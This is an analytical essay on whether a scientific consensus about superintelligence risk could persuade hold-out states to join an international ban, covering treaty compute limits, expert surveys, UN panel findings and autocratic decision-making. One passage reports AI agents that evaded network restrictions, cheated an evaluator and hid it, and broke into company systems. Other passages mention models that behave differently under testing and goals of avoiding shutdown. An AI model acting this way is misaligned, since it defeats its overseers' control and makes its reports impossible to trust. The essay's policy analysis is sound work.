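# Whether a scientific consensus on AI risk could bring rogue states into an international agreement

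## The argument and its terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain that matters. Nobody has built one, but the leading AI companies are trying to. A growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to forbid it by international agreement. They mainly fear loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system and the harm could extend to human extinction. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to back a ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

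If one superintelligence anywhere can kill people everywhere, an agreement to halt development protects nobody for long if it leaves out even one country capable of building one. Sceptics therefore ask what happens if North Korea, or another government they distrust, refuses to join.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that no nation would reject a ban if it understood the threat. They make this argument in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, a government that understood how lethal superintelligence would be, and how far everyone is from making one do what its operators intend, would have no reason to rush ahead. Its rulers would fear for their own lives, so they would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it.

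On Yudkowsky and Soares's reading of the evidence, building superintelligence is "global suicide" and would bring the builder no benefit. They think people who expect some state to defect wrongly picture a technology with a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble.

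The argument therefore depends heavily on exactly what a ruler comes to believe. Believing that AI might kill us all is not enough, because a 5 percent chance also counts as "might". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, set a lower bar in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that even this should be enough to move world leaders. Perhaps it should, but 10 percent is much closer to the gamble that Yudkowsky and Soares admit a state might take than it is to suicide, so a ruler who accepted that estimate would not yet hold the belief that the argument requires.

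Yudkowsky and Soares cite North Korea as evidence for their side, since it flouted international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders understand that a nuclear war has no winners. The example supports the claim that such rulers avoid acts they know to be fatal, but it also shows a ruler building a dangerous weapon and keeping it. The comparison works only if a ruler sees *building* superintelligence as the equivalent of *firing* the missiles, and the nuclear case gives him no reason to. He knows what nuclear weapons do because people have seen them used, and he knows who would retaliate.

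Yudkowsky and Soares also have a fallback in case one ruler never understands the danger. He probably still would not try to build superintelligence if the heads of the major powers (their list includes Washington, Beijing, Berlin and Tokyo) all believed that their own survival was at stake and made it clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept military force as a last resort. This fallback requires the ruler to understand how the coalition would respond, even if he understands nothing about AI.

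### The premises

The answer takes a few paragraphs on their page, and it contains at least six separate claims.

1. **Experts come to agree on the danger.** If they do not, any government can find a respectable scientist who will tell it what it would like to hear, and rulers have no common belief to act on.
2. **The agreement reaches the rulers of hold-out states and convinces them.** A hold-out state is any state, friendly or hostile, that stays outside an agreement. If the message does not get through, or the ruler takes it for a rival's trick, the scientists can be right and unanimous and he carries on regardless.
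3. **Those rulers put their own survival first.** A ruler who cares more about an ideology, his family's succession or his grip on power may understand the danger perfectly well and accept it.
4. **Given the belief, restraint serves that survival.** This fails if the ruler thinks that a rival will build superintelligence whatever he does. His own restraint then saves nobody, and he may prefer to have his own hands on the thing.
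5. **He can trust others to keep the bargain.** If he cannot, he may stay out, or sign and cheat, while sincerely wishing that everyone would stop.
6. **The convinced states can press the few who remain unconvinced.** If they cannot, one capable ruler who shrugs off the warning is enough to undo the whole arrangement.

Voluntary joining requires all of the first five. If each had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. They are surely not independent (a ruler who trusts foreign inspectors probably trusts foreign scientists too), so the figure only illustrates how quickly the overall probability falls when several plausible steps are all required. All five also have to hold for every state that could do the damage.

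Pressure on unconvinced states would partly protect against all this, but the great powers will apply it only if they have themselves come to believe in the danger, concluded that restraint is in their interest and found a way to trust one another. The argument therefore depends more on Washington and Beijing than on Pyongyang. Scher and colleagues judged that as of mid-2025 the American and Chinese governments were not concerned enough to agree to a halt.

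There is already some evidence that belief in the danger does not produce restraint by itself. Scher and colleagues point to Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization but runs an AI company. He has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. He presumably wants to live, but he does not expect that the others would stop if he stopped. A head of government could reason in the same way.

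### What an agreement would contain

A *moratorium* here is an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, which calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. That would be a consensus that superintelligence has become *safe*. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for how to win over rogue states instead needs a consensus that superintelligence is *deadly*, without which rulers have little reason to join. Continued disagreement among experts would therefore prolong an existing moratorium but make it harder to create one.

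Yudkowsky and Soares have also published a model text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government that accepts this definition can hardly argue afterwards that superintelligence is harmless, but it can still argue that it is building something else. The draft therefore includes a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

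The limits apply mainly to *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run advanced AI, because chips are expensive physical objects and frontier development takes thousands of them, whereas algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Both the draft treaty and the proposal by Scher and colleagues ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and place runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under supervision. The ceiling is low, about a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. States would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities.

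*Verification* is how parties check that others keep the agreement. Here it includes tracking chips from the factory onwards, inspecting data centres, watching power consumption, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues assume that China and the United States will each suspect the other of hiding chips, and they rely on verification to make the agreement work despite that distrust.

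*Free-riding* means enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides without exercising restraint oneself. A state with no AI industry that declines to sign is hardly a free rider, since it gives up nothing and endangers nobody. The worrying free rider keeps training increasingly capable systems for profit or military advantage, plans to stop just short of the point where they become too dangerous, and counts on everyone else's restraint to keep the overall risk down. Nobody knows where that point is, which is why the drafters set the limit so low.

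*Joining* an agreement means signing and ratifying it, and *complying* means doing what it requires. A state can do either without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their draft that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against their spread, while North Korea did so as a former signatory. A poor country without advanced chips, on the other hand, would comply with a compute limit even if it never joined the agreement. The self-preservation argument is meant to get states to do both. A ruler who expects to die if anyone builds superintelligence has a reason to sign and comply, at least as long as he believes that others are complying.

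### Others who argue from shared interest

Advocates across the movement for a ban use the same reasoning but propose different amounts of coercion. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, relies on it most heavily. *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, his 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. He proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition, but does not discuss what the coalition would do if a state refused.

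*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes nearly the same claim about interests but puts much less weight on it. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. His case for feasibility rests mostly on the chip industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs, and NVIDIA in the United States supplies most of the designs. States inside the agreement could respond to an outsider's project with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, whether or not the outsider had changed its mind.

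Browne and Miotti describe what is in a state's interest, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe what a ruler would do once he recognised that interest. A government can fail to recognise its own interest, so the first claim could be entirely true without leading any state to sign.

The campaign group PauseAI applies the argument to China. Its *FAQ* suggests that a more controlling government has more reason to fear an uncontrollable technology, and that China should want a treaty if it guarantees that other nations stop too and is sufficiently enforced. With these conditions, PauseAI concedes that fear of AI will not bring China into a treaty unless China can also be sure that its rivals will stop.

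MIRI's own policy staff hedge the most. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks better, but they also propose security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for those who join, sanctions where incentives fall short, and measures to disrupt a project if necessary. They start with the United States and China because those two have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country, including reluctant ones. The underlying difficulty, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, is that AI capabilities bring real benefits and states do not want to fall behind their rivals, even though it is in no one's interest to build machines that go rogue. The *Summary* places persuading the holdouts late in the sequence, after the two leading powers have tested verification on each other and other countries have begun to join.

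### The label "rogue state"

The states that sceptics have in mind are usually called "rogue states", a name American officials gave them. *Rogue States*, a 2023 dissertation by the historian Matthew Frakes, traces the idea to the Reagan and first Bush administrations, when officials began to treat state-sponsored terrorism, regional aggression and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a single threat. Libya, Panama and Iraq were the first examples. The best-known statement of the idea is *Confronting Backlash States* (1994), in which Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, urged the United States to contain and eventually transform a handful of regimes that were resisting the worldwide trend towards democracy and free markets. He listed Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya.

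"Rogue" soon replaced "backlash". The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders, in *Setting Boundaries* (2006), counted one use of "rogue state" in the Congressional Record for 1987 and 77 for 1999. The government then dropped the term. Richard Boucher, the spokesman for the U.S. Department of State, said at the *Daily Press Briefing* of 19 June 2000 that the category had "outlived its usefulness" and that the same countries were now "states of concern". The security scholar Wyn Bowen, in *Rogue States* (2000), called the decision welcome and overdue. The change lasted only months, until the George W. Bush administration took office and brought the old term back.

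Critics object that the label is applied to America's adversaries but not to other states that break the same rules. American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes Cuba's place on the list to the influence of Cuban Americans. According to the entry, Syria was left off because Washington wanted its help in the Arab-Israeli peace process, and Pakistan because of old ties. Saunders also considers Pakistan's omission inconsistent, since it was spreading weapons technology and had links to many of the listed states. Many European governments rejected the term outright. The scholar Robert Litwak, whom Saunders quotes, replies that the designation was based on real and threatening behaviour abroad in every case except Cuba's. Both points can be true, since most of the listed states had done what Washington accused them of, as had some that it left off.

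The official definition hardly helps to rebut the critics, because it includes hatred of the United States among the defining attributes of a rogue state. The White House set it out in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the 2002 National Security Strategy. In the same chapter, the White House argued that deterrence is less likely to work on the leaders of rogue states because they are more willing to take risks, "gambling with the lives of their people". That claim directly challenges Yudkowsky and Soares. If it is right, North Korea's rulers are a poor example of self-preservation. But a ruler with a good bunker can gamble with his people's lives and expect to survive. Superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it would kill him too, so even a ruler as callous as the White House described could want a treaty.

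### Which hold-outs matter

For an agreement on AI, a state's reputation matters less than what it could do if it stayed out.

Some hold-outs could build superintelligence themselves, and any one of them would defeat the agreement by refusing to join. The most dangerous of these hold-outs would be the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up.

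Other states could not build a superintelligence but could host or supply someone who would. They might have cheap power and room for data centres, or a factory that makes something nobody else can. Several are rich, friendly countries that nobody would call rogue. A Dutch government that declined to control ASML's exports would do far more harm than a hostile government in a country with no chip industry. Hosts also tend to be easy to spot. Miotti mentions that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

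The remaining hold-outs matter only as a bad example. They have no advanced chips and no prospect of getting many, so no dangerous AI work happens on their territory. But other governments may ask why they should accept burdens that a neighbour has refused. North Korea probably belongs in this group for now, or at worst among the possible hosts, and a coalition could tolerate its refusal for some time as long as the country couldn't get advanced chips.

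It could not do so indefinitely. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take a hundredth of that in a little over four years, a level the draft treaty leaves unsupervised. Unless the parties also stop research on better algorithms, which both MIRI drafts would restrict, states that at first only set a bad example will become potential builders of such systems without acquiring more chips.

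## How far experts agree that advanced AI is dangerous

A scientific consensus can win over a ruler only if it exists, and people who say that it does may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.
2. The chance of this is substantial, say 10 percent or more.
3. Catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.
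4. The danger begins at a level of capability that experts can identify in advance.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires experts to be close to certain that advanced AI would be deadly. If the risk of dying were 10 percent, a ruler could still decide that a fair chance of dominating the world was worth it, and one who took power in a coup has probably accepted worse odds already. A risk of one in three or one in two would deter many more rulers, though perhaps not all of those whose cooperation matters. An agreement must also forbid something specific, so its drafters need to know at least roughly when AI development becomes dangerous.

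### What researchers answer in surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025. They invited people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, responded. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But about 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

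Researchers' answers about AI risk changed with the wording of the question, and not always consistently. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. It should have been no higher than the first median, because every extinction through loss of control is also an extinction through AI advances. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but researchers with settled views would not double their estimate for a more specific description. Forecasts of dates varied even more. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked about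 automating every occupation, they gave even odds only by 2116.

Most researchers who answered accept that catastrophe is possible, and about half call it substantially likely. Hardly any can have thought it nearly certain. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so at most about 15 percent of respondents could have answered 95 percent or higher. The real share is surely much smaller, because reaching 15 percent would require everyone else to have given the lowest answers possible.

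Treaty advocates emphasize these numbers. Scher and colleagues claim a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems with goals their makers did not intend) is a significant threat that needs to be addressed. They cite the survey's 38 percent figure, a 20 percent estimate from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a 10 to 25 percent estimate from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use the same survey and an older one to set the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent in their model of the race between states. The evidence in both papers supports the claim that the risk is substantial, but falls far short of supporting the phrase "global suicide".

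Some experts do hold that view, but estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, above 95 percent from Yudkowsky, 46 percent from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 10 to 20 percent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and below 0.01 percent from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of human power. Most are also overall estimates, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares claim only to know what happens if someone builds superintelligence with today's methods. An expert who says 20 percent overall might say 60 percent on that condition, because he expects humanity to hold back or find better methods first. The question behind the 38 percent figure comes closest to that condition, since respondents were asked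 to assume that AI would outperform humans at every task, but it didn't specify the methods. Support for near certainty may therefore be somewhat wider than the headline figures suggest, but it is not a consensus.

In a newer survey, experts gave higher probabilities to a much milder event. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the years 2025 to 2030, as Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, with dangerous AI capabilities highest at 21.5 percent. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had intangible effects on the scale of a civilization, and a single very bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. A ruler who read the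 survey closely would learn that experts think AI could soon do very costly damage, but the survey would not give him reason to fear for his life.

Researchers also disagree partly because they are familiar with different ideas. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts.

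Sceptics may doubt the danger because they haven't read about AI risk, but it is just as possible that people who are already worried are more likely to read about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how strong such selection can be. People who attended a talk on the subject at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average before the talk began, about three times the mean among AI researchers.

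### What scientific panels have agreed on

A panel's report is a better guide than a survey to what a government would hear, because the panel's members have to agree on statements they will put their names to, while a survey collects private guesses.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. According to Computer Weekly, contributors to the 2024 interim version disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, but broadly agreed that governments should try harder to understand the risks. Thirty-three countries contributed to the full report, published in January 2025. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), experts still disagreed about how likely a loss of control was and how soon it might happen, and some believed it could end in "the marginalization or extinction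 of humanity". The second edition, published in February 2026, again found that experts differed widely on how likely it was.

Bengio does not think the disagreement is a reason to wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with several colleagues, accepts that opinions vary on how likely a catastrophe is, but argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. That is a sound reason for a government to spend money on safety, but a weaker one for a ruler to give up a weapon he thinks his rival wants, because he also has to consider what he might lose by giving it up.

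The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members, including two from China, two from the United States, one from Russia and one from Iran. All serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) states that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The report represents a "broad consensus", though members were not expected to endorse every point. It is probably the most useful document so far for the self-preservation argument, because scientists from several of the countries that sceptics worry about have put their names to it.

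Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel examined the accident in a September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, but did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel declined to predict such an event but also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

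The brief defines loss of control broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A runaway program that damages some servers could meet this definition, so even if all experts agreed that loss of control is coming, they would not necessarily agree that everyone will die.

A government that dislikes the findings could also criticize the panel for its reported conflicts of interest. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

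### Where the danger begins

Experts agree very little on where the danger line lies. Most proposals for a treaty use training compute as a stand-in for capability, and Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international control at 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousand-fold range. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10<sup>25</sup>, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports from 10<sup>26</sup>. Some of this spread reflects different purposes, since the threshold at which developers must file a report can sensibly differ from the one at which they must stop. But much of it comes from ignorance, because the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern that better algorithms keep shifting.

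Testing the systems directly would be better, but the tests are not good enough. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which changing the prompt can alter a result considerably, and they cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which says that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who has pointed out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may be harmless too. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. The UN panel adds that some models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. If experts cannot measure how dangerous today's systems are, they will struggle to say at what point future systems become deadly, and experiments suggest that people cooperate much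 less well when they do not know where that point is.

### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The statement offers one way around expert disagreement by placing the burden of proof on those who say superintelligence is safe. People can sign it whether they put the risk at 5 percent or 95, or think that nobody knows. The number of signatures therefore measures support for caution, not how likely the signatories think disaster is. If a ruler accepts this burden of proof, expert disagreement becomes a reason for him to stop. But self-preservation alone is not enough reason for him to accept it, because he still has to decide how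 much risk the potential gains are worth.

The warnings of September 2026 came from people who build the systems. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the swarm of agents in the Hugging Face episode would have been catastrophic if it had had the same goals but greater capabilities. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would count as a catastrophe in the MIT and Queensland survey even if it killed nobody. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace its advances and promised outside evaluators access to his company. Elon Musk also agreed, writing, "Dario is right."

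On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from Amodei, Altman, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue and Bengio. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could threaten all of humanity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" but conceded, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

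The executives' warnings are some evidence about the science, because they see internal results that outsiders do not, and companies seldom volunteer that their product might be dangerous. But a few people at competing firms agreeing within days of one another is very different from scientists reaching the same result independently. The executives also have a great deal of money at stake. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for a concentration of power in Anthropic's hands, and Amodei himself wrote that developers would lose no commercial advantage from coordinated pacing and the United States would lose none of its lead. A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker gives up so little by making it. A reader in Beijing might also notice that Anthropic's policy chief followed the essay with a call to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

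The warnings are best treated as informed industry opinion. In response to suspicions of a marketing stunt, Bengio correctly pointed out that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. But those experts agree on what the agents did in the summer of 2026, not on what a superintelligence would do. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training, so he presumably does not believe that the next step would be suicidal.

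### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' better arguments do not require the confidence that LeCun's figure of 0.01 percent implies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

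One reason to share that doubt is the way AI systems learn. A system can find out within seconds whether a proof or a piece of code works, and it improves over millions of attempts. Running a ministry or outmanoeuvring a hostile government offers no such feedback. If that difference persists, AI could surpass every mathematician and still be mediocre at political scheming. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to adopt AI slowly, which would give societies time to respond, and their advice to governments centres on resilience.

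Other sceptics doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry about losing control of AI, but they count the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* among the strongest replies to the idea of such an explosion. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as research advances, and that a single bottleneck can hold back a process even when everything else in it has sped up. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues also cite, doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, superintelligence is less deadly and states have less reason to race for it.

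Forecasters are also less alarmed than the signatories of open letters. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 of those percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first posted in 2025 and since updated.

These arguments mostly concern whether superintelligence will arrive and how fast. Someone could accept all of Thorstad's reasoning and still think that superintelligence would kill everyone if it arrived. The arguments have also become harder to defend this year, as Amodei reports that AI's contribution to building its successors has sharply accelerated progress since the summer. But the self-preservation argument fails even if the sceptics are wrong, because they are serious scholars and a ruler who wants to keep building advanced AI can quote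 them in good faith.

### How agreement on climate change formed

Climate science offers an example of a scientific consensus that has been measured. In a 2004 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of research papers on climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing it. John Cook and colleagues (2013) rated almost 12,000 abstracts. About a third took a position on the cause of recent warming, and 97 percent of those attributed it to human activity. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009) polled earth scientists and found 82 percent agreement overall, with 75 of the 77 climate specialists who were actively publishing on the subject in agreement.

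Surveys on AI risk ask people to estimate a probability without preparation, and the answers aren't based on a body of measurements that a reviewer could check.

Agreement on the climate was also slow. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, said in its first assessment in 1990 that it did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for at least a decade. In 1995 it found that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence. It called the human role in warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007, "extremely likely" in 2013 and "unequivocal" only in 2021, with new temperature data coming in throughout.

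Climate scientists came to agree on the cause of warming that was already happening. The closest equivalent in AI is the statement that AI agents sometimes disobey instructions and that developers cannot yet guarantee they will obey. The UN panel reached broad agreement on this within a year of its creation. Climate scientists took far longer to agree on how severe warming would be, which is closer to what a frightened ruler would want to know. An American panel estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC was still giving the same range in 2013.

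### Whether agreement could come first

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may get it too late to use it. This delays action on most AI risks, but it is a worse problem for extinction, because no one would survive the only direct demonstration that superintelligence kills everyone. Agreement on that risk therefore has to come in advance, from theory or from lesser failures. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts saw about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity. Later surveys asked questions too different for a strict comparison, but there is no sign that a decade of further theoretical argument has produced agreement.

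Smaller failures get a faster response. The Hugging Face episode led to a UN brief and a change of position by the head of Anthropic within about two months. But the episode could support opposite conclusions. The panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", though it was more concerned that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. A government that accepts the first reading will want better security. It would have reason to support a halt only if it accepted the second and also thought that nobody could fix the training methods in time. Every accident that humans survive is ambiguous in this way, because their survival can be taken as evidence that the danger is manageable.

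Deliberate experiments might do better. Righetti proposes first deciding what result would convince a policymaker, then designing a test around it, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs with AI help could make a biological weapon. Similar tests for loss of control might show that the best available safeguards fail repeatedly, and more often as systems become more capable. Such results could plausibly bring most experts to agree within a few years that the risk is well above 10 percent. Experts would still have to extrapolate from systems that humans can study to one that they cannot, and that extrapolation is what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about.

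Time is short if Amodei's worry about the next 6 to 12 months is even roughly right, and the UN panel's next annual report is not due until May 2027. Governments can act before scientists agree. They signed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC attributed any warming to humans. But that convention set no binding limits on emissions, whereas a moratorium would require states to give up what may be the most valuable technology in the world. If leaders have to decide on a moratorium in the next few years, experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe will most likely still range from negligible to overwhelming, with many close to the 5 percent risk that Yudkowsky and Soares admit a reckless state might take.

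## Whether scientific warnings persuade leaders of closed states

Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a ruler would have to hear this and believe it before he changed his policy. An American president can hear it directly from the head of an AI company, but Kim Jong Un would have to hear it from subordinates who depend on his favour, and they would be telling him that foreign scientists want him to give something up.

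### How expert knowledge becomes policy

Political scientists usually start from the work of Peter Haas, who edited a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization* on *epistemic communities*, networks of professionals with recognised expertise on a problem and a claim to advise on it. Members of such a community can come from several countries and disciplines, but they share beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, some basic values and a preferred kind of policy.

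In Haas's account, experts gain influence when a crisis or a new technology leaves officials unsure what will happen, and even what their own country's interests are. The officials turn to people who seem to understand the problem. Because experts in different capitals belong to the same network, rival governments get similar advice. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries or on advisory boards, where they can keep pressing their views after the crisis has passed. Governments gradually come to see their interests differently and adopt similar policies without being forced to.

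Haas's own research includes an authoritarian state. When Mediterranean governments began to negotiate over pollution in the 1970s, Algeria was a one-party state whose president, Houari Boumédiène, saw environmental protection as a luxury that would take bread from Algerians. In a 1989 article, Haas described how the clean-up plan gave marine scientists around the Mediterranean money, equipment and prestige, which helped them change their governments' policies. Algeria eventually supported the controls. But its scientists could test the water off Algiers themselves, and the controls did not require the army to give up any weapons.

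Part of such a network exists for AI. Since 2023, Western and Chinese computer scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, were among those who proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao has some standing with the leadership, since Xi Jinping wrote him a letter of praise that June. Professors also lecture the Chinese Politburo, and at a session on AI in April 2025 Xi said that the technology carried risks never seen before. North Korean and Iranian scientists have had no visible part in the dialogues. Experts also still disagree about how likely catastrophe is, so governments will hear different things from different advisers.

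### Where an autocracy breaks the chain

A dictator's advisers have reason to keep bad news from him, and he has reason to choose less capable advisers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain the second problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A capable adviser is better at recognising threats, but also at judging when a plot against the ruler would succeed. An insecure ruler therefore prefers loyal but less capable advisers, which leaves him less well informed about everything else too.

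China's Great Leap Forward is the worst known case of officials hiding bad news. In 1958 local officials reported enormous grain harvests because their superiors expected them, and the state based its share on those false figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the problem with Mao Zedong in 1959, Mao dismissed him and launched a campaign against others who might agree with him. Tens of millions of people starved. Mao needed no specialist knowledge to understand a famine in his own country. An official would find it much easier to leave a warning out of a briefing if it concerned a technology that does not exist yet.

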